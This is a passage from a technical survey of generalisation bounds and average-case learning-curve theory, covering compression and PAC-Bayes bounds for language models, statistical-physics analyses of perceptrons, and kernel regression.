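The *KL divergence*, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It measures how much information it takes to get from the prior P to Q. If Q always picks the same model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the resulting bound is almost the description-length bound.

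Spreading Q out reduces the penalty. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well with any value in an interval of width 0.1. A uniform Q on that interval adds ln 20 (4.3 bits) to the divergence, compared with 32 bits for storing the exact value. The saving is largest for networks whose weights can change a lot without raising the loss. The drawback is that the guarantee covers a network with weights drawn at random from Q.

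In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used randomised networks of this kind to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. Wilson notes that their bounds on handwritten digits were informative for real labels and vacuous for noisy ones. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues trained networks inside a small random subspace of the weights and stored the result in few bits. They showed with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. By the square-root formula, a bound that low requires the network to be described in at most about 4,000 bits, even if it makes no training errors.

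### Twenty tokens per parameter

Language models are a good test because their training sets are enormous. They learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. For a fixed amount of computation, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained at this ratio. If such a model has N parameters that can each be stored in b bits, then K = bN and n = 20N. N cancels, so the square-root term is √(b ln 2/40) for a model of any size. This is 0.26 of the loss range with four bits per parameter and 0.13 with one bit.

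Two conditions of the derivation fail here, because the tokens of a text depend on each other and the loss has no upper limit. The loss, measured in *nats*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is infinite if that probability was zero. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, so a bound above that is vacuous.

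One way to restore independence is to count whole documents as the examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models this way. But a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi and colleagues report that the bounds therefore required compressing the models by a factor of more than 100, which severely degraded their performance.

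Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count tokens instead. They hold the training contexts fixed and bound the average loss expected if each next token were redrawn from its true distribution given its context. For each token, the difference between the expected and the actual loss has a mean of zero, given everything that came before. The running sum of these differences is therefore a *martingale*, and Azuma's inequality limits it much as Hoeffding's limits a sum of independent terms. The resulting guarantee covers new continuations of the training contexts but does not directly cover new documents.

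To limit the loss, Finzi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a small amount α of uniform guessing. No token then has a probability below α/V, where V is the number of possible tokens, and the loss is at most ln(V/α). They also replace Azuma's inequality with one that uses the measured variation of the loss. Let C be the description length in nats per training token, which is K ln 2/n plus a negligible term. Their bound on the gap is

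C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding the weights,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token and √(2C) comes from the mixing. The leading term is now proportional to C instead of √C, which helps when C is below one half. The table compares the two versions at 20 tokens per parameter, taking 10.8 nats as the range for the square-root formula.

| Bits per parameter | Square-root formula, share of the range | Square-root formula, nats | C ln V + √(2C), nats |
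|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.53 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

In Finzi and colleagues' example, with three bits per parameter, all the terms together add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2. The bound is far below 10.8 but nearly twice the training loss. They evaluated it on the Pythia models, whose training data and checkpoints are public, with the weights rounded to four bits, and it improved as the models grew. The improvement came from the lower training loss and the two smaller terms, because the two largest terms do not change with size when every model has four bits per parameter.

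### Requential coding

Further progress depends on shorter descriptions of the trained model. Rounding the weights gives a file whose size is proportional to the number of weights, however little the model has learned. *Prequential coding* avoids this by describing the training data instead. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model, the sender transmits each batch of data in compressed form, and both train on it. The receiver ends up with the same trained model, but the file also contains every unpredictable detail of the training data.

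The method in *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) leaves out most of that detail. It uses a *student*, the model that the code describes, and a *teacher*, which usually has the same architecture and trains on real data. The sender and receiver both have the untrained student, the training rule and a random seed. Each training step goes as follows.

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. Because the seed is shared, both sides can produce the same list.
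2. The sender uses the teacher to accept one candidate, with a rule that favours text the teacher finds more probable than the student does. The rule is designed so that the accepted batch has the same distribution as text written by the teacher.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The receiver generates that candidate, and both sides train their copy of the student on it.

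Together, the messages from all the steps describe the student. The receiver needs neither the teacher nor the real data. On average, a message takes about KL(Q‖P) bits plus a small overhead, where Q is the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's.

For example, suppose the student gives heads a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 60%. Transmitting 1,000 particular tosses takes 1,000 bits with the student's probabilities. The divergence between the two distributions is only 0.029 bits per toss, so transmitting a sequence sampled from the teacher's distribution takes about 29 bits, or at most 44 on average with the overhead. If the two distributions were identical, only the overhead would remain, however random the tosses were.

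Qiu and colleagues shorten the code in two further ways. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes noise that the student would otherwise have to copy. They also occasionally reset the teacher to the student's weights and train it on real data until its loss returns to its previous level. The student is not updated during this time, so the training adds nothing to the code.

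Producing the file would be infeasible, because the sender would have to search through about 2^KL candidates for each batch. But the bound needs only the length of a code that exists. This length is calculated by drawing the batches directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The real length varies randomly around the calculated one, and the difference is estimated at under 1% for a model with 100 million parameters.

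For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about one bit per parameter. Larger models reach the same loss with fewer bits than smaller ones, even with a hundred times as many parameters. Wilson had predicted such an effect, and methods that store at least one bit per weight could not have shown it.

Finzi and colleagues' bound uses these lengths. It was evaluated on models trained on two billion characters of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Qiu and colleagues split into single characters. The bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Uniform guessing among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats. At 20 characters per parameter, the bound for the largest model was 0.26 nats above its training loss. Under the bound's formula, that gap corresponds to roughly 0.4 bits per parameter.

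They also trained models with up to a billion parameters on FineWeb, another collection of web text, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With the amount of data fixed, the bound fell along with the true test loss as the models grew. At one bit per parameter, the bound is about 0.7 nats above the training loss under the formula. For the billion-parameter models, their bound was below the one from four-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does not increase the loss. The number of bits per parameter also fell as a power of model size. If that trend continues, the gap between the bound and the training loss will shrink towards zero.

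### Fine-tuned models and safety judges

Guarantees are easier to obtain for fine-tuning because the base model can be part of the code. Its billions of weights were fixed in advance, so the code only has to describe the change to them.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this to training in which a program checks each of the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. The answers are random even for a fixed prompt, because the model samples its tokens. The paper rewrites each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and a table of random numbers. The distribution of those numbers is the same for all models, so the bound can treat them as additional data. Sampling 64 answers per prompt makes the extra penalty negligible.

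They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, without restricting it severely. They then trained a second copy to imitate the first, changing it only through a very small set of numbers rounded to five levels. The guarantee covers this compressed copy. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and 6–11% below the compressed copy's measured accuracy. Since the base model scored less than the guarantee, the improvement from training must carry over to new problems of the same kind. The samples contained between about 440,000 and 2.5 million problems. For mathematics, the penalty for description length was at most 8 points, which by the formula allows a change of about one kilobyte.

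*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rate of language models that check whether another model's answers are safe. In one case, Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned a judge with eight billion parameters by changing one number in each of its 32 layers. These numbers take two bits each, or 64 bits in total. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so they use one scale for all the layers, which reduces the description from 576 bits to 80.

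With 10,000 labelled examples, this saving lowers the penalty in the square-root formula from 14.4 to 5.7 percentage points. Lamb and colleagues use a sharper PAC-Bayes inequality, which helps especially when the training error is low. If the judge errs on 5% of the training examples, that inequality guarantees a test error of at most about 8%. If it makes no errors, the guarantee is 0.7%. Across five judges and four data sets, they found that the simplicity of the change affected the guarantee more than the size of the base model did.

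Both results require new data to come from the same source as the training data. For the judge, the source includes the model whose answers it checks, so a new version of that model invalidates the guarantee. Lamb and colleagues also state that the base model must be independent of the examples used for the bound. This is hard to verify when the examples are public and the base model's training data are undisclosed.

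### Which model the guarantee covers

Most of these bounds do not cover the originally trained network. PAC-Bayes bounds usually apply to a randomised network, Finzi and colleagues' bound to one with rounded weights and smoothed predictions, and requential coding to the student. If the original model is better than its compressed version, the guarantee does not cover the difference. Zhu and colleagues' compressed copies kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the models they imitated, so the difference is sometimes substantial.

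One solution is to deploy the model that the bound covers. Wilson stresses that these bounds apply to models with fixed weights, and Lamb and colleagues' guarantee covers the fine-tuned judge exactly as it would run.

Bazinet and colleagues have another answer, which leaves the original model f alone. They train a simpler model h that has a good bound. Whenever f is wrong about an input, either h is wrong too or the two models disagree. Therefore

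test error of f ≤ test error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

A fresh unlabelled sample is enough to estimate the last term, because checking whether two models disagree requires no labels. Suppose h has a guaranteed error of at most 16.6%, and the two models disagree on 3% of 5,000 new images. Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.7 percentage points for sampling error, so f has an error of at most 21.3%, with a total failure probability of 10% if each step has 5%. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and to language models that classify product reviews. Like Negrea and colleagues' surrogate, h replaces f in the part of the proof that is difficult for f, but h is an actual trained model, and using it doesn't require knowing where the noise in the data is. The method bounds f's error but does little to explain why f generalises, since the bound doesn't depend on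 f's own complexity.

### The distance to the real error

A bound can be informative and still be far above the error. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for an instruction that would make a language model recognise hate speech well. Their prior was the probability that a language model assigned to the instruction's wording, given a short description of the task. Of the instructions they tried, "Is this hate speech?" had the best bound, an error of at most 46.8%. Its test error was 11.2%. The bound used at most 160 examples and is barely non-vacuous, since a coin toss would be wrong half the time.

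In language-model pretraining, the real gap is close to zero. Finzi and colleagues note that it is extremely small compared with the other parts of the loss when a model sees its data only once or a few times. Nearly all of the 0.26 nats by which Qiu and colleagues' bound exceeds the training loss is therefore slack. About two thirds of it comes from the term √(2C), which results from limiting the loss and which Finzi and colleagues consider pessimistic and probably avoidable. Without that term, the bound would be about 0.1 nats above the training loss.

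Defenders of these bounds also point to how they change with model size and training. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the description grew faster, so the bound was best after about one pass. The bound therefore predicted the gradual overfitting that repetition causes. Agreement with the test loss in a single pass is weaker evidence, because the bound is the training loss plus a penalty, and with fresh data the training loss already follows the test loss closely. Any explanation has to come from the penalty. With four-bit rounding, only the penalty's two smaller terms shrink as models grow, whereas with requential coding the largest terms shrink too.

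### No bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that some slack is unavoidable. They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true error for every source and every algorithm. If a class has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, then any estimate computed from the sample and the returned rule is off by about 1/8 or more for some source and algorithm.

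The proof compares two algorithms on the kind of source that makes a class with infinite VC dimension unlearnable. The class can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, coin tosses fix the true labels, and the sample has 500 examples. The first algorithm returns one fixed labelling whenever the sample agrees with it, and by luck this is the true labelling, so its test error is 0. The second returns a random labelling that fits the sample, so it labels the unseen inputs at random and has a test error of about 25% or more. Someone who sees only the sample and the returned labelling cannot tell the two situations apart, because in both they see a random labelling that fits 500 examples. Any estimate of the test error based on that information must therefore be off by at least about 12.5 points in one of the two situations.

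A bound that also uses the algorithm could tell these two apart, but Gastpar and colleagues show that such bounds have limits too. They study rules that multiply the inputs by fixed weights and take the sum modulo 11. Any two different rules agree on only one input in 11, so a learned rule is either perfect or wrong on 91% of inputs. Suppose an algorithm prefers some of these rules and has fewer examples than there are weights. It does very well if the true rule is one it prefers. But a different rule could have produced the same sample, and then the algorithm fails without any sign of it in the data. For such algorithms, any estimate of the error is off by about 0.45 or more at least 40% of the time, averaged over sources. In this setting, an algorithm that learns some sources well therefore cannot have an accurate error estimate for all of them.

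This is consistent with the description-length bound, which holds for every source but is tight only for some. In the example with 1,000 inputs, nearly every labelling takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so the bound on the gap is 0.83 for both algorithms, which is valid but too large to be useful. If the true labels followed a rule that takes ten bits to describe, and the algorithm found it, the bound would be 0.10. The choice of prior determines in advance where the bound will be tight, and one can check afterwards from the file size and training error whether a particular model is one of those cases.

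Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for large models state the sources or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. They acknowledge the opposing view that uniform tightness is unimportant, since one can check a bound on the model at hand. That check is enough for a guarantee, but Wilson's larger claim that the bounds explain deep learning also requires a reason why training on real data produces models with short descriptions. He cites evidence that neural networks, and large transformers in particular, favour simple functions and that real data have simple structure too, but he regards the stronger preference of larger models as an open question. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own result. They can calculate from a model's loss curve that it has absorbed little information per token, but they cannot explain why the curve has that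 shape.

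## The case for predicting the typical outcome

Since the 1980s, statistical physicists have tried to calculate the shape of *learning curves*, which show how test error changes with the number of training examples. They treat test error much as they treat the pressure of a gas.

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. The laws of motion would let them all gather in one half of the container, so a bound on the pressure that covered every possible arrangement would be useless. But such arrangements are extremely rare. Even with only 100 molecules, the chance that they are all in the left half is less than one in 10³⁰. The ideal gas law leaves out these cases and predicts the pressure accurately. In machine learning, the possible training sets are like the arrangements of molecules. Some are so unrepresentative that any model trained on them fails, but if they are rare enough, the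 error of a typical training run can still follow a simple formula.

This work began with the *perceptron*, a model that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the sum. Camilli, Contucci and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data*, trace it to Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida. In 1988 Gardner calculated what fraction of all possible weight settings fits a given number of randomly labelled examples. Random labels follow no rule that a model could learn, so Györgyi and Tishby (1989), in *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule*, took the labels from a second perceptron instead. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, set out a general framework for feedforward networks. They assumed that noisy training produces a network at random, with better-fitting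 networks more probable and the noise level acting as a temperature. Simon and colleagues write that this tradition largely shaped their own 2026 programme.

### A student perceptron and its teacher

In the standard example, a teacher perceptron has d weights, drawn at random. It labels n random inputs, each with d independent Gaussian coordinates, and a student perceptron is trained on only these inputs and labels. The two give a new input different labels only if it falls between their dividing planes. The student's test error is therefore θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. An angle of 18 degrees gives an error of 10%.

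Usually, many students fit all n examples. *Gibbs learning* picks one of them at random. In *Bayes-optimal* learning, all of them vote on each new input, and no method has a smaller average error. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) also considers the maximum-margin student, whose dividing plane is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

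A perceptron with d weights has VC dimension d, so worst-case theory gives an error of order d/n after n training examples. The statistical physics calculation gives the same rate when n is much larger than d, and also gives the constant factor. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, compares the constants with general bounds for any class of VC dimension d.

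| Student | Physics calculation | General bound | Physics calculation at 100 examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random consistent student (Gibbs) | 0.625 d/n | 2d/n | 0.62% |
| Maximum margin | 0.5005 d/n | – | 0.50% |
| Vote of all consistent students (Bayes) | 0.442 d/n | d/n | 0.44% |

For the perceptron, the general bounds are too high by factors of 3.2 and 2.3.

The Bayes constant, 0.442, comes from an equation that Buhot and colleagues derive for the cosine of the angle between the teacher and the best student. At large n/d, the equation gives an error of d/(2.264n), or 0.442d/n, where 2.264 is the value of a Gaussian integral.

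The Gibbs constant then follows from geometry. Given the labels, the teacher is equally likely to be any consistent student, so the angle between two random consistent students is the same as the angle between either one and the teacher. Let R be the cosine of this angle, and give every weight vector length 1. The average of many consistent students has squared length R, and its dot product with the teacher is also R, so its cosine with the teacher is R/√R = √R. In high dimensions, this average student gives the same answers as the vote. For small angles, replacing R with √R divides the angle by √2, so the Gibbs constant is 0.442 × √2 ≈ 0.625. Opper and Haussler (1991), in *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm*, found that the same ratio holds in the limit for noisy examples.

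An argument about information connects the physics to the VC dimension. Suppose 90% of the consistent students answer +1 to the next input and 10% answer −1. The vote is wrong with probability 10%, and a random student with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The teacher's answer provides 0.47 bits of information on average. In general, a random student's error is at most half the number of bits. The n labels together provide at most log₂ of the number of labellings that the class can produce, which the VC dimension limits. A learner that picks a new random consistent student after each example therefore makes, on average, at most about (d/2)·log₂(n/d) mistakes on the first n examples, or 0.72·d·ln(n/d).

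Summing the errors predicted by the physics calculation gives a total of 0.625·d·ln(n/d) mistakes, so the general bound on the total is only about 15% too high. That bound holds for any distribution of inputs and any distribution of teachers. Haussler and colleagues prove the table's bounds for a single prediction separately, and these are much looser.

### Averages over training sets

The constants in the table are averages over teachers and training inputs and, for Gibbs learning, also over the students that fit the examples. VC theory covers even the worst of those students.

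An easier calculation, which physicists call the *annealed approximation*, gives a different answer because it averages differently. A student with error ε fits all n examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Students with a small error are rare, because the share of weight vectors at an angle θ = πε from the teacher is roughly proportional to (sin θ)^d. The average volume of consistent students with error ε is therefore roughly proportional to (sin πε)^d (1 − ε)ⁿ. When n is much larger than d, this is greatest at ε = d/n, which is 60% above the correct 0.625 d/n.

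The approximation is wrong because a few unusual training sets leave many more consistent students than the rest and dominate the average. Suppose 99% of training sets leave one millionth of the weight space and 1% leave one hundredth. The average is about one ten-thousandth, a hundred times the typical value. Averaging the logarithm of the volume instead, and then undoing the logarithm, gives 1.1 millionths.

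Physicists therefore average the logarithm of the volume over training sets, which they call a *quenched* average. This is hard to calculate directly, so the *replica method* averages the k-th power of the volume for whole numbers k, as if there were k copies of the student, and then extends the resulting formula to k = 0. The method can also describe extreme cases. Engel, Van den Broeck and Fink used it to calculate the largest test error among all the consistent students.

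A quenched average describes a single training run only if different training sets give nearly the same result. Physicists usually assume they do when d is large. In simulations by Buhot and colleagues, the variance of the test error shrank towards zero as d grew, and the errors extrapolated to infinite d agreed with the theory.

### Sudden transitions

A learning curve can also have a different shape from the bound, as it does when each weight of the teacher and the student can only be +1 or −1. There are then 2^d possible students, and the finite-class bound limits the error of any consistent one to about 0.69 d/n, which falls smoothly as n grows.

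The finite-class argument treats every student with an error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) improves on this by sorting the students into shells of equal error and counting the students in each. The shell of students that differ from the teacher in j weights has "d choose j" members, each with an error of εⱼ = (1/π)·arccos(1 − 2j/d). The expected number of them that fit n examples is the size of the shell times (1 − εⱼ)ⁿ. If n grows in proportion to d, the size of the shell grows exponentially with d while (1 − εⱼ)ⁿ shrinks exponentially. So for large d, the expected number of consistent students in a shell is either enormous or practically zero.

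Just below 1.448 examples per weight, students with errors of about 25% may still fit the data. Above this value, every shell is empty except the teacher's own, so any student that fits the data is perfect. The bound therefore drops abruptly from about 25% to zero. The finite-class bound has no such drop, and it can guarantee a perfect student only when it falls below the smallest possible non-zero error, about 0.64/√d, which requires n to grow like d^1.5. For 1,000 weights, that means about 34,000 examples instead of roughly 1,450.

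The true transition comes earlier still, at 1.245 examples per weight for Gibbs learning according to the replica method. Exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights are consistent with this value. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) proved that a transition exists when the inputs, like the weights, are +1 or −1. It showed that at 2.0821 examples per weight, the probability that any student other than the teacher fits the data vanishes as d grows. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) found that jumps can occur when the weights are discrete, whereas the error falls like 1/n when the weights vary continuously and the training error is a smooth function of them.

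The curve can also depend on which rule in a class is the true one. Haussler and colleagues consider rules that output 1 when every variable in some subset of N yes/no variables is 1. If the true rule always outputs 1 and the inputs are random bits, each example rules out about half of the remaining variables. With 1,000 variables, about one is left after ten examples, and there is a 99.9% probability that none is left after 20. The VC and finite-class bounds require on the order of 1,000 examples. If the true rule always outputs 0, the error falls gradually, without a jump. The class and its VC dimension are the same in both cases, so any bound based on them alone is also the same.

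Haussler and colleagues' result still covers the worst consistent student, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. It requires a finite class, and the analyst has to know the input distribution and how many rules have each error. The result belongs partly to each tradition because it fixes the source of the data but makes no assumption about which consistent student the algorithm finds.

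### Measured learning curves

Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, compared the VC bounds with the errors of real networks. Their earlier conference paper, *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, describes the experiments. In the majority task, a network without hidden units received 50 bits and had to output 1 if more than half were 1. In the threshold task, it received 50 numbers between 0 and 1 and had to decide whether their sum exceeded 25. Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks at each of many training-set sizes from 40 to 500 and tested each network on 2,048 new inputs. A harder version of each task, for networks with hidden units, reversed the correct answer whenever an extra input bit was 1.

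With real-valued inputs, the error fell like 1/n. On the simpler threshold task, a 1/n curve explained 99.6% of the variance in the transformed data, compared with 94.3% for an exponential curve. The errors were below the theoretical bounds only by a roughly constant factor. With binary inputs, the error fell exponentially and moved increasingly far below the bounds. The evidence was less clear for the harder binary task, where a test with simulated data did not favour the exponential curve. The results exclude the runs that failed to fit their training data, which were between 4% and 13% of the total.

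These results show that problems with the same VC dimension can differ greatly in difficulty, as the physicists expected. But Cohn and Tesauro concluded that the worst-case bounds might be more relevant to average performance than people had realised. Physicists had predicted that error would fall exponentially if there was a gap between the perfect networks and the rest, with no network having an error just above zero. Cohn and Tesauro saw the exponential curves but found no evidence of the gap. The universal learning framework offers another explanation. A perceptron with 50 binary inputs can compute only finitely many rules, and when a finite class contains a perfect rule, the error of a consistent learner must eventually fall exponentially.

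### Proofs of the physics formulas

The replica method is not a proof. Haussler and colleagues wrote in the 1990s that it gives exact results when used correctly, but that nobody had rigorously justified one of its steps, an exchange of two limits. Seung and colleagues found that two simpler approximations, the annealed approximation and the high-temperature limit, generally give the wrong learning curve when the student cannot represent the teacher's rule exactly.

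Mathematicians have since proved many of the formulas by other means. Camilli and colleagues report that Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for a perceptron with continuous weights, and that Talagrand proved the Gardner–Derrida formula for a broad class of perceptrons with binary weights at high temperature. In 2019, Barbier and colleagues proved the replica predictions for Bayes-optimal learning in a family of models that includes the teacher–student perceptron.

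Learning methods that are not Bayes-optimal are harder to analyse. Camilli and colleagues study a perceptron that learns to separate two Gaussian clouds, and derive upper and lower bounds on the quantity that determines its training and test errors. The bounds differ only in the order of one maximisation and one minimisation, so if the order makes no difference, they coincide and give an exact formula. Camilli and colleagues have not proved in general that the order makes no difference, but they found numerically that it makes none in several settings with common loss functions. The objection therefore applies to particular calculations that lack a proof, and simulation can test those.

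### Invented teachers and Gaussian inputs

A second difficulty is that real photographs are not labelled by a teacher perceptron, and their pixels are not independent Gaussian numbers. This is a concern because, in the results above, changing the inputs from real numbers to bits changed the form of Cohn and Tesauro's learning curves, and changing the true rule removed the jump for the yes/no variables.

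Physicists reply that many details of the data may have no effect on the error when a model is large, just as the gas law holds for different gases. Camilli and colleagues cite work on how far Gaussian mixtures can reproduce learning curves on structured or real data. Another reply is that researchers can measure the relevant properties of the real data and put them into the formula, as they do for kernel regression. Both replies need testing on real data, because the perceptron calculations alone cannot show which details matter.

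Novikov (2026) warns in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* that agreement with a measured curve can be weak evidence for a theory. He considers a learner that only remembers situations it has met. If situation k occurs with probability p_k, the error after n examples is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ over all situations. When the situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially. When p_k is proportional to 1/k², it falls like 1/√n. This learner does not generalise at all, yet its error can follow the kind of power law also seen in the training of large neural networks. Predicting only the shape of a curve is therefore an easy test for a theory. The test of the perceptron calculation was harder, because the calculation predicts the constant factor without fitting any parameter to the measurements.

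### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of the average to rigorous worst-case bounds. They propose *learning mechanics*, a theory of how networks change during training, built from solvable models, limits such as infinite width, and laws found in experiments. They expect the idea behind the bounds of Wilson and of Finzi and colleagues, that networks find simple or compressible solutions, to be largely right. But they want to know how the architecture, data and training process produce such solutions.

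Proponents of typical-case analysis are optimistic because, unlike the molecules in a gas, every weight and gradient in a network can be recorded, and the equations of training are known exactly. They think the obstacle is complexity. Their best practical example is the learning rate, the size of each training step. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, but a theory of infinitely wide networks shows how to rescale the weights and steps so that it stays nearly constant. Engineers can then tune a small model and use the same setting for a large one.

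Critics consider this weak support for a paper entitled *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that most of the research explains effects that experimenters had already found, and that toy models or direct experiments can produce the same rules for the learning rate. Some also report that engineers who train large language models do not find the theory useful. Others object that a theory of aggregate quantities such as the loss does not describe the algorithms inside a particular network, so it could not help anyone audit that network. Simon and colleagues partly agree. They leave the internal mechanisms to interpretability research and hope to provide foundations for it. They also argue that theories of small parts of the system are already useful, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.

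Other critics think a theory of data is missing. If sophisticated theories of the learning process still explain little about the largest models, the explanation may lie in the structure of text and images. Simon and colleagues reply that theories of both learning and data are necessary, and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. Its absence is a serious gap in a programme that aims to predict error, because any average-case calculation needs a description of the data.

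They also propose a decisive test. The loss of large models falls as a power of model size, amount of data and computation, and a good theory should predict the exponents before anyone measures them. They acknowledge that no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings.

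## The average test error of kernel regression in closed form

For kernel ridge regression, an average-case calculation needs only the following information about the data: the kernel's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, the target coefficients v₁, v₂, … (the amount of each eigenmode in the true function), and the noise variance σ². In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon and colleagues give four equations for computing the average test error from these quantities together with the number of training examples n and the ridge δ (which no longer denotes a failure probability). The equations are approximate, but they apply to any kernel and any input distribution.

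The regression chooses fitted coefficients v̂₁, v̂₂, … that minimise the sum of the squared training errors plus δ·Σv̂ᵢ²/λᵢ. Its average test error follows in four steps.

1. Find the effective ridge κ, the positive number that solves n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ.
2. Compute the learnability of each eigenmode, Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).
3. Compute the overfitting factor, E₀ = n/(n − ΣLᵢ²).
4. The average test error is E₀ × (Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²).

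The right-hand side of the equation in step 1 falls steadily as κ rises, so a computer can find the solution quickly.

If the training sample represented the input distribution perfectly, ridge regression would multiply each true coefficient by λ/(λ + δ/n). With a real sample, the average multiplier is λ/(λ + κ). Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, show that κ is always larger than δ/n, by at most Σλᵢ/n. A finite sample therefore acts like an additional ridge, even when δ is zero. They call κ the "signal capture threshold". A mode whose eigenvalue is nine times κ has a learnability of 0.9, and one whose eigenvalue is a ninth of κ has a learnability of 0.1. More data lowers κ, so modes with smaller eigenvalues become learnable.

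The average fitted coefficient of mode i is Lᵢvᵢ, which falls short of the true coefficient by (1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ. The bracket in step 4 is the sum of the squares of these shortfalls plus the variance of the noise in the test labels. Noise therefore contributes to the bracket in the same way as signal in a mode with zero learnability.

The factor E₀ is there because the fitted coefficients vary from one training set to another. The variance of coefficient i is Lᵢ²/n times the test error. The test error appears here because everything the model misses, whether noise or unlearned signal, disturbs the estimates of the modes it does learn. Adding the variances to the bracket gives

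test error = bracket + test error × ΣLᵢ²/n,

and solving for the test error gives E₀ times the bracket. If the true function is zero and the labels are pure noise of variance 1, the test error is E₀ itself.

### An example with 200 equal modes

Suppose a kernel has 200 eigenmodes with equal eigenvalues, the ridge is zero, and there are 100 training examples. The true function has a mean square, or signal power, of 1, and the noise variance is 0.1.

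The equation for κ is 100 = 200λ/(λ + κ), so κ = λ and every mode has learnability 0.5. The squared learnabilities add up to 50, which gives E₀ = 100/(100 − 50) = 2. Because all modes have the same learnability, the missing signal has power 0.25 regardless of how the signal is spread among them. The test error is 2 × (0.25 + 0.1) = 0.70, compared with 1.1 for always predicting zero.

If the features are Gaussian, we can check the answer for this kernel against an exact result. The inverse-Wishart calculation that gave the exact error of least squares also works when examples and features swap roles. With N features and n < N − 1 examples, the exact average test error is (1 − n/N) + σ²(1 + n/(N − n − 1)), which is 0.701 here.

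### A fixed supply of learnability

The 200 learnabilities of 0.5 add up to 100, the number of examples. Simon and colleagues prove that the learnabilities always sum to the number of examples when the ridge is zero, and call this a conservation law.

Learnability measures how well kernel regression fits a target function f of unit size from a single training set without noise. It is the average product of f and the fitted function over the input distribution. For an eigenmode, it lies between 0 (nothing learned) and 1. If each function in a complete set of uncorrelated functions of unit size is used in turn as the target, the learnabilities add up to exactly n, the number of training examples, at zero ridge and to less than n with a positive ridge.

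The proof starts with the fitted coefficients, which depend linearly on the true ones, so v̂ = Tv for some matrix T. The sum of the learnabilities is the trace of T (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is the same for every choice of functions. Rearranging the product inside the trace shows that it equals the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹, where K is the n × n table of similarities between training inputs. When the ridge δ is zero, this matrix is the identity, whose trace is n. The result is exact for every training set with an invertible K, not only on average. In an experiment with ten points on a circle, Simon and colleagues used each of the ten eigenmodes as the target in turn. The learnabilities added up to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks.

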